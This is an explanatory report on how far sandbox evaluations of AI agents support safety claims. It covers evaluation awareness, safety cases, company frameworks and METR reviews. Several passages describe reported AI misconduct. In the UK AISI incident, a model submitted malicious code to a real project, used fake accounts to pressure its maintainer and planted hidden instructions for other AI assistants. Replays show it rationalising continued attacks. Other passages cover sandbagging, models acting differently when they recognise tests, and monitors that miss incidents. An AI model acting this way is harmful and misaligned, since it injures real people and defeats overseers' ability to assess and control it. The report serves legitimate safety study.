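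A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. peralice gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covers a single task and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that the effect of awareness measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

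### The attack of July 2026

All these experiments concern models that behave better when they recognise a test. A model might also behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real and nobody can get hurt. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made this question urgent.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute gave several models hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts on two exercises, according to its incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs.

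In the worst case, Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. According to The Record, the institute also said its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

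It is unclear from the transcript what Mythos 5 believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned at one point that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, "is genuinely real". Yet it called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If a mistaken belief explained the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

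### The replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary from which the model continues. The investigators produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information. Some were facts the model might have discovered, such as that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. Others were more direct, stating for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target or that an attack would have consequences for real people.

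Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another program generated plausible replies to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. The investigators ran 25 replays at each of nine steps, from no additions to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. They counted a replay as an attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

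The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 replays, which puts the underlying rate above about 89 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the people were real and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is alarming given such a plain prohibition, but a large drop from 25. The explicit order influenced the model far more than the facts, which should have been enough to stop it.

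Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be interpretable.

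Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was fake. The model also became more likely to call the target fake as the attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the model had seen in the 25 replays with all 16 additions. It found that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and in favour of a link in one.

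The investigators call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They suspect training rewarded this, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data and say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

### What the replays show about awareness

The replays are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it sincerely believed the exercise was a game and would have stopped if it had learned the truth. The model could use the added facts to answer a question correctly but didn't use them to change its plan, so the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause. Tests that ask a model what it would do may therefore be unreliable, since its answers could be much better than its conduct twenty hours into a difficult job.

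The replays do not show that Mythos 5 behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. They were simulated, so the model may have treated the added facts as part of the fiction. It raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9 percent of the replays, but it may have suspected this in others without writing it. The added facts also came from the model's own summary, whereas in normal use limits on a task would usually come from the user or the developer.

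Most importantly, the investigators varied the model's information about its target, not its belief about whether someone was judging its behaviour. A model that suspects the target is fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test exaggerates the danger. The test can also hide the danger if the model holds back because it suspects its conduct is being tested. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" can mix these two suspicions, even though they can push a score in opposite directions.

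Järviniemi and colleagues saw both suspicions in a larger experiment, in which they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each exercise two to five times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
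|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 percent is hard to interpret because the model may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. These models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they identified the exercise as a test of their conduct far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. Repeating the 100 exercises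 with this awareness suppressed in the newer models would help, since a large rise in attacks would be strong evidence against the training explanation.

GPT-5.5's zero has a different weakness, which is that the model might well attack if practical obstacles were smaller. When it held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned such obstacles, like being unable to create an account, rather than harm or the rules. Opus 4.8's 8 percent may also be too low, because the model gave similar reasons and ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs.

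An agent that does harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can be wrong about that, so evaluators should not dismiss an attack just because the model said it was in a simulation. Models sometimes say this when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76 percent in OpenAI's own internal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it online, and it broke into real systems.

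### Why silence is weak evidence

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs. When the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named such a test as all or part of the purpose 45 percent of the time.

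Suppose the model had noticed the test in all of those 45 percent of runs and mentioned it in 2 percent. It would still have noticed in 43 out of every 98 silent runs, or 44 percent, so knowing that a run was silent would lower the estimate by only one percentage point. The 45 percent may be too high, because the question invites the model to look for a hidden purpose. But Anthropic's readings of Mythos Preview support the same conclusion without asking the model anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also says, in its summary of the Mythos 5 results, that awareness is "not always verbalized".

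There are ordinary reasons why a model might not mention that it has recognised a test. Its written reasoning is not a complete record of its computation, and most of it concerns the task. The model can respond to a sign that a task is artificial without putting it into words. If a developer penalised remarks about testing during training, the model would make fewer of them but might still recognise tests just as often.

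Awareness can be built into the calculation used for the backup agent. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, and assume the worst, that it always behaves well in those runs. Only the other runs say anything about its conduct in service, so n clean runs give a 95 percent limit of

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

Suppose an AI agent completes 300 test runs without misuse. An evaluator who counted only the 2 percent of runs in which the agent said it suspected a test would put its misuse rate below 1.02 percent. If the agent recognised 45 percent of the runs as tests, the limit would be 1.8 percent. Volkswagen's software recognised essentially every laboratory test, so no number of passes could set a limit.

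The formula gives the tests too much credit if recognition isn't random. In its audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested most often in certain kinds of scenario, including threats to shut the model down and high-stakes jobs with a lot of autonomy. If a model recognises the most tempting scenarios and misses the mild ones, only the mild runs still count, and the limit applies only to them. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion, which is mildly encouraging.

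### More realistic tests

One remedy is to remove the signs that give a test away. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding sessions that the tested models could barely distinguish from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So realistic tests are possible, at least for coding and for the models of early 2026, but the result has to be checked again for each new model.

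However realistic a test's details are, a model could learn to suspect a test from the temptation alone, because testers choose unusual situations. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 of an agent's jobs is a test, and that every test contains an exposed password, compared with 2 in every 1,000 real jobs. Even if each test is a perfect copy of a real job, an agent that finds a password has about a one in three chance of being in a test. If the tests instead use a temptation that arises in 1 real job in 100,000, the chance is 99 percent.

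Evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by using temptations that are common in real work, or by mixing tempting tasks with many dull ones. But rare and dramatic situations often matter most for safety, and tests of those situations will still be recognisable.

Tests built from records of real use, like OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT conversations, contain fewer signs that they are tests because real people wrote the messages, but they still include few examples of rare dangers.

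### Readings from inside the model

Internal measurements can be used to look for test awareness that a model doesn't state, but they also need validation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its translation tool on 465 transcripts of real internal work as a control. It found signs of awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3 percent), compared with 7.6 percent in the audits, so the tool doesn't flag awareness indiscriminately. But the internal work was mostly routine, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real jobs with higher stakes.

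It is harder to say how often the translation tool misses a model's awareness of being tested, because nobody has a set of transcripts in which that awareness is known for certain. Anthropic also tried a simpler detector, based on a direction in the activations. Its readings were noisy and agreed only weakly with the translation tool's, so at least one of the two is inaccurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of undetected awareness among its limitations.

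Suppression experiments are more useful than detection alone because they let researchers estimate how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. If misuse of the password stays at zero when researchers suppress awareness, the clean score becomes more credible. If misuse rises, the developer has found a problem that didn't show up in ordinary runs, though it would still need to check that the suppression hadn't just made the model less competent or careful. Outside evaluators usually can't run these experiments because the experiments require access to the model's internals.

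### Comparison with the field

Road measurements exposed Volkswagen, and the closest equivalent for an AI agent is a record of what it does for real customers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control of advanced models should shift from pre-release tests towards staged deployment and live monitoring. The great advantage of field data is that the model rarely suspects it is being tested, if Anthropic's 0.3 percent is typical.

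Data from real use are also slow to collect for rare events. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every kilometre, so a few trips revealed a discrepancy of 15 times or more. If only 2 in every 1,000 real jobs contain an exposed password, an agent must do about 150,000 jobs to encounter 300 that do, which is the number of runs in the sandbox test. By then, any harm that the test missed may already have happened.

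The developer can compare common behaviours, such as opening files unrelated to the task, much sooner. It could copy Europe's allowance by stating before release how far the field rate may exceed the sandbox rate. If the field rate were three times as high, the developer would have to find out why before relying on the sandbox again. The agent may have recognised the sandbox, or real companies may have messier files.

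## What sandbox evaluations count for in AI safety arguments today

A model has no field record before release, so the case for releasing it has to begin with tests. Developers use these tests in three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, they claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a propensity argument, they accept that it can but claim that it doesn't tend to. In a safeguards argument, they claim that something else would stop the model if it tried, or if a user made it try. For the backup agent, they might claim that it can't work out how to move money with the exposed password, that it can but leaves the password alone, or that the payment service would block the transfer.

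### Where the arguments came from

AI researchers began writing such arguments down as safety cases in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). Three correspond roughly to those above, and the fourth is for very capable systems, where developers would defer to AI advisers that had earned their trust.

Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024), a worked template for an inability argument about hacking. The developer first describes how the model could cause serious harm, then chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the attack, sets the test conditions and reports the results. If the feared attack is a novice using the model to take over a hospital's network, one proxy task might be breaking into a single unpatched server. Any model that could take over the network could also break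 into the server, so a model that fails the proxy task can't take over the network.

Because of that last step, the proxy should be easier than the real attack. The UK AI Security Institute's imitation company network was easier because it had no defenders. If Claude Mythos Preview had failed there, the lack of defenders would have strengthened the inability argument. But a proxy can accidentally be harder than the real attack, for example if the sandbox has no internet access and the attacker would normally look up a manual.

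In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined how much confidence such an argument deserves. They worked through an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to hack and found it hard to justify numerical estimates of confidence, although trying to produce them improved the argument. Part of the difficulty is that doubts accumulate. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is about 77 percent.

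They also proposed having language models play a panel of experts who estimate confidence in each basic claim, compare reasons and revise. That makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since the models may all miss the same things. Their advice to rank the ways an argument could fail, so that developers investigate the most important first, is probably more useful in practice.

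### When the claim is that the model can't

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation leads testers to underestimate the model, which is the dangerous error in an inability argument because it makes the model look safer than it is.

The underestimate can be large. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as better prompts, tools and software that splits a task into steps. Most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An attacker who steals or rents a model can add such techniques long after the developer has finished testing.

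The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Suppose a model breaks into the server in 12 percent of runs, and its developer treats anything below 20 percent as a pass. The developer has measured the success rate of a single attempt but is making a claim about an attacker who has no reason to stop after one. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times and see which attempt worked succeeds with probability 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 percent.

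A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested a remedy in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without it. A little further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but it requires people who can supply good demonstrations, and for the most dangerous skills there may be few or none. The researchers had also trained the models to hide the skill themselves, and abilities that a model hid in some other way might be harder to recover.

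### When the claim is that it doesn't tend to

In a propensity argument, the dangerous error is to underestimate how often the model misbehaves. The causes include tests that are too mild, lenient graders and models that recognise that they are being tested.

The same runs usually can't support both a capability argument and a propensity argument. To find out whether the backup agent can misuse the password, testers should tell it to and give it all the help they can, but they must not tell it to when testing whether it tends to do so. A propensity test that finds no misuse is also ambiguous, because a model that never moves the money may be well behaved or may just not know how.

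Developers sometimes use this ambiguity to their advantage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes one claim about the model's alignment assessment, the tests and audits that look for misalignment (goals or behaviour its developer didn't intend). It then claims that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. The propensity argument therefore depends on an inability argument, because a clean assessment would have been much weaker evidence if the model had been able to deceive its examiners.

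Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure. The first of its eight main claims about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight the company relies on. Several later claims assume that somebody would have noticed if a model were severely misaligned.

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) mainly objected that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the alignment assessment. The blogger nostalgebraist had made a broader complaint about an earlier model's system card, suggesting that the tests would have shown the same things if the model were deceptive and misaligned.

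The arithmetic is the same as for the helicopter with a possible control problem. Suppose testers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerously deceptive. Suppose also that a safe model would pass the assessment 95 percent of the time and a deceptive one 80 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive falls only to 4.2 percent. If a deceptive model would pass 10 percent of the time instead, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. Nearly all the value of the assessment depends on how often a deceptive model would pass, and a system card of clean results doesn't show that rate. Training a deceptive model and checking whether auditors catch it would give some idea of the rate, though only for the kind of deception the trainers thought of.

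### When the claim is that safeguards would stop it

When a sandbox test measures safeguards, the dangerous error is to overestimate them, usually because the people attacking them in the test aren't good enough. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety argument step by step for an agent inside an AI company that might leak secret data. A red team, people paid to attack the system, designs models that try to leak the data in a copy of the workplace. The developer then has to show that the red team got the best performance it could from those models, that the safeguards will work at least as well in the real workplace, and that the estimate for real use is conservative.

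The second of these is easy to neglect. The personal blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the same August report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, and retroactively worsened its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. A laboratory test can show that a classifier is hard to fool, but not that it is switched on everywhere it should be.

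In its argument about safeguards inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If monitors catch each attempt 30 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. But attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent. If the model has found a place the monitors don't cover, they will miss every attempt it makes there.

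A search that Anthropic made in 2026 shows how hard it is to know a monitor's miss rate. After three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that its first search, of about 141,000, had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. However, finding four out of four known cases is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a miss rate as high as 53 percent. The four may also have been easier to detect than other incidents, since they had already been found once.

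### What the company frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The frameworks differ in how much they specify about the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies the least in advance. The company writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead require a "strong argument" at each threshold. For misaligned models in important roles, the argument must be that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This argument may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, it may add evidence about monitoring, restrictions and propensity. For the most advanced systems, analysts should consider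 that an AI may have manipulated the evidence.

This flexibility helps because a fixed test becomes useless once every new model passes it, but it also means nobody can say beforehand what would count as failing. The recommendations aren't binding on Anthropic either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critics' objection that the third version of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. The policy's stated reason is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

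OpenAI is more specific about elicitation. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it says evaluations should approximate everything the expected attacker could extract from the model. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a possible "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. A model that reaches those scores gets a deeper examination, which may involve outside experts. If the model has a High capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it.

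The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one, intended to warn the company before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking, and the company began preparing its response, although it judged that the model had not reached the critical level. A model needs a safety case before its public launch if it reaches a critical level, but not if it stays below the alert threshold.

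Developers sometimes add safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology that July on similar grounds. Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is the right approach if the main concern is underestimating what the model can do.

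### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further than any of the three on the quality of tests. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models.

Signatories to the code must evaluate models rigorously, with results that are reproducible and hold outside the test. Elicitation must be at least state of the art. It should minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, and match both the skills of realistic attackers and the way people are expected to use the model. Testing teams should have enough engineering support to look for software bugs and refusals that would make a model seem weaker than it is. The code gives 20 business days as a guide to how long most evaluations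 need.

The developer must also set a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, how accurate similar assessments have been, and improvements to the model after testing. This is AI's closest equivalent to the margin that the EU's driving regulation requires, but the code gives no number and no method for calculating one. A developer could decide that a small margin is enough, and an official would have trouble proving that it isn't.

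Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The first exception makes sense for a minor update. It also allows a comparison with an earlier model to replace an outside test.

Outside testing can be narrow. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It didn't check compliance with any threshold in the company's policies or assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR states all of this openly, but a reader who sees "independently evaluated" may assume a much broader examination.

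### How much credit a pass receives

None of these frameworks uses the helicopter engineers' four levels of credit, but the uses of sandbox results fit them fairly well.

| Use of the sandbox result | What the developer does with it | Level of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming before release | Fixes the faults it finds | De-risking |
| Automated tests that reach an alert score | Examines the model more deeply | Critical point analysis |
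| Alignment assessment, alongside monitoring and experience with earlier models | Counts it towards a rating of low risk | Partial credit |
| Capability tests that stay below a threshold | Doesn't apply the safeguards tied to that threshold | Full credit, in effect |

The second and last rows can describe the same test. If the score is high, experts examine the model more closely, much as test pilots fly the worst conditions that a simulation has identified. After a low score there may be no closer examination, and a test meant only to find cases worth examining then becomes the evidence that there are none. The model may go to customers without the extra safeguards, whereas a helicopter still has to be flown even when its critical point analysis finds no problems.

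A low score receives full credit only in effect, because staff can overrule it and the developer usually has other reasons to think that a small model is harmless. Full credit is easy to defend when the model is far below the threshold. A model that can't write a working program will not take over a hospital's network, however badly the testers elicited its abilities. Closer to the threshold, a low score needs support that an aircraft authority would routinely expect, such as measurements of how far earlier sandbox scores differed from what people later achieved with the same model.

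A developer can also apply one model's risk assessment to another. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If the existing risk assessment covers the stronger model, Anthropic can rely on it for the weaker one. Anthropic had already tried this approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found the risk of sabotage from its models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the analysis for Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which it would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

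That is good practice, since a stated limit on reuse is roughly what engineers call a domain of validation. But two models with similar scores for programming ability can differ in how often they misuse a password. It is therefore safer to reuse the argument for another model when it claims that the model can't do something than when it claims that the model is unlikely to do it.

### When the tests stop discriminating

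An inability argument needs tests that the model fails, and Anthropic has been running out of them for research and development by AI. In February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. By then, most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, with scores too near the top to show any limit. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

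Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and had all said the model couldn't replace a researcher, the sample was so small that up to 17 percent of the staff might still have thought it could. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

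By August, Anthropic had changed what it measured. Under its policy, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. For example, if the effective computing power behind models multiplied by 9 in a normal year, it would multiply by 81 in a year at double speed. A sandbox can't measure the speed of AI progress, so the evidence has to come from the company's own records.

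METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined non-public data on how fast the company's research was moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

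### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The August report's argument about misalignment covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from late July in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public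 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Of the three arguments, METR accepted the one from inability and gave little credit to the other two. Anthropic should be more worried by this than reassured by the agreement on "low", because the inability argument will stop holding as models improve, and the other two are supposed to be ready by then. Good tests of inability are also becoming scarce.

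Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They examined the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't rerun the tests. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text and did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

Anthropic seems not to have answered this review in public, but it did respond to the study of research speed in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, broadly accepts METR's conclusions. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. White also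 accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Access has improved since the misalignment review. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto their published risk analysis. Anthropic announced in April that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Other developers have also allowed somewhat more access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside the companies, which METR conducted for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

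Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that more access solves the problem, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas an aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft. Even so, METR's reviews are a good deal better than no check, because they have exposed weak evidence that Anthropic's own process let through.

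### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they don't rely on a single sandbox score and that nobody can test a catastrophe for real. In its pilot study, Anthropic combined capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It found that this evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while avoiding detection, and less about others. A model would have to get past all of these checks to do serious damage, so a flaw in one test needn't matter much.

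How much this helps depends on whether the checks can fail together. Suppose each of three checks would miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the model can hide its intentions from every check at once, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 11 percent, and a fourth check with the same weakness would barely reduce it. The August report's claim about covert capabilities therefore matters a great deal, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that it may have underestimated them. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an independent opinion.

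Staged release is the second part of the developers' case. A company can give a model to a few customers first, watch what happens and expand access if nothing goes wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei counts the delayed release of Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety. A small first stage limits the damage from unexpected problems and provides field data on common behaviours, but very little on rare ones.

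Monitoring in use is meant to cover what the trial was too short to show, and it can catch problems that no tester imagined. It helps more with harm that builds up slowly or that staff can reverse than with a single act they can't undo.

Staged release also offers the least protection inside Anthropic, where the company expects most of the risk from misalignment. Its staff give new models access to code, training data and research before any customer can use the models, and the internal-only model in the August report had no public release to delay. This internal use is the first stage of deployment and one of the most sensitive, and the decision to begin it depends largely on sandbox evaluations.

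## What a sandbox evaluation would have to show before it counted

When an AI company starts using a new model internally, it decides for itself whether the sandbox results are good enough. No authority has said what those results must contain. The aviation and road rules suggest nine requirements, and AI researchers have proposed versions of several of them.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) comes closest to a full list of what a sandbox evaluation would have to show. Under its scheme, a sandbox result supports a claim about deployment only as far as six assumptions hold. The sandbox must be realistic in the ways that matter, the tests must cover the relevant situations, the monitors must record what happened, the sandbox must contain any harm, the results must carry over to the real setting, and someone must be responsible for reviewing them. Singh and colleagues then grade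 the evidence on fifteen dimensions and cap the claim at the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on.

One of the paper's examples resembles the backup agent. An agent does well on simulated websites and tools, and its developer concludes that it can safely use real accounts. The test records may be excellent, but nothing shows that permission controls would contain the agent on a real account, so the support for the conclusion gets the lowest grade, "Absent". The scheme gives no probability of harm, and evaluators still have to judge which dimensions a claim depends on, but they can't compensate for a missing safeguard by running more tests.

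In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They assessed it as they would an argument from a safety-critical industry. They praised its clarity, but they couldn't tell which decision it was supposed to support, what "the AI model" included, or how long the conclusion would remain valid.

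Two other papers measured the gap between simulation and reality. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with real use. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li et al., 2026) ran the same smart-home tasks in a simulator and on real lights.

In the last column below, "inference" marks a step that follows from the engineering rules by analogy, without a specific proposal from these researchers.

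| Requirement | Engineering rule behind it | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stated claim, and how far a decision will rest on it | The FAA's rule that applicants name each objective; the helicopter influence levels | Claim and decision: Singh and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues. Influence level: inference |
| 2. A described deployment domain | The operational design domain in the EU driving regulation | Barrett and colleagues |
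| 3. A qualified harness and grader | DO-330 and ISO 26262 | Testing the instruments: Zhan and colleagues. Qualification levels: inference |
| 4. Comparison with real use, on tasks not used to build the sandbox | EU rules on validating virtual toolchains | Williams and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues |
| 5. A margin for uncertainty | The same EU rules; the helicopter confidence ratio | The EU Code of Practice asks for a margin. A method for calculating it: inference |
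| 6. Evidence on awareness and elicitation | None in the vehicle standards; Europe's on-road emissions test is the nearest precedent | Awareness: Williams and colleagues. Deliberate underperformance: Barrett and colleagues |
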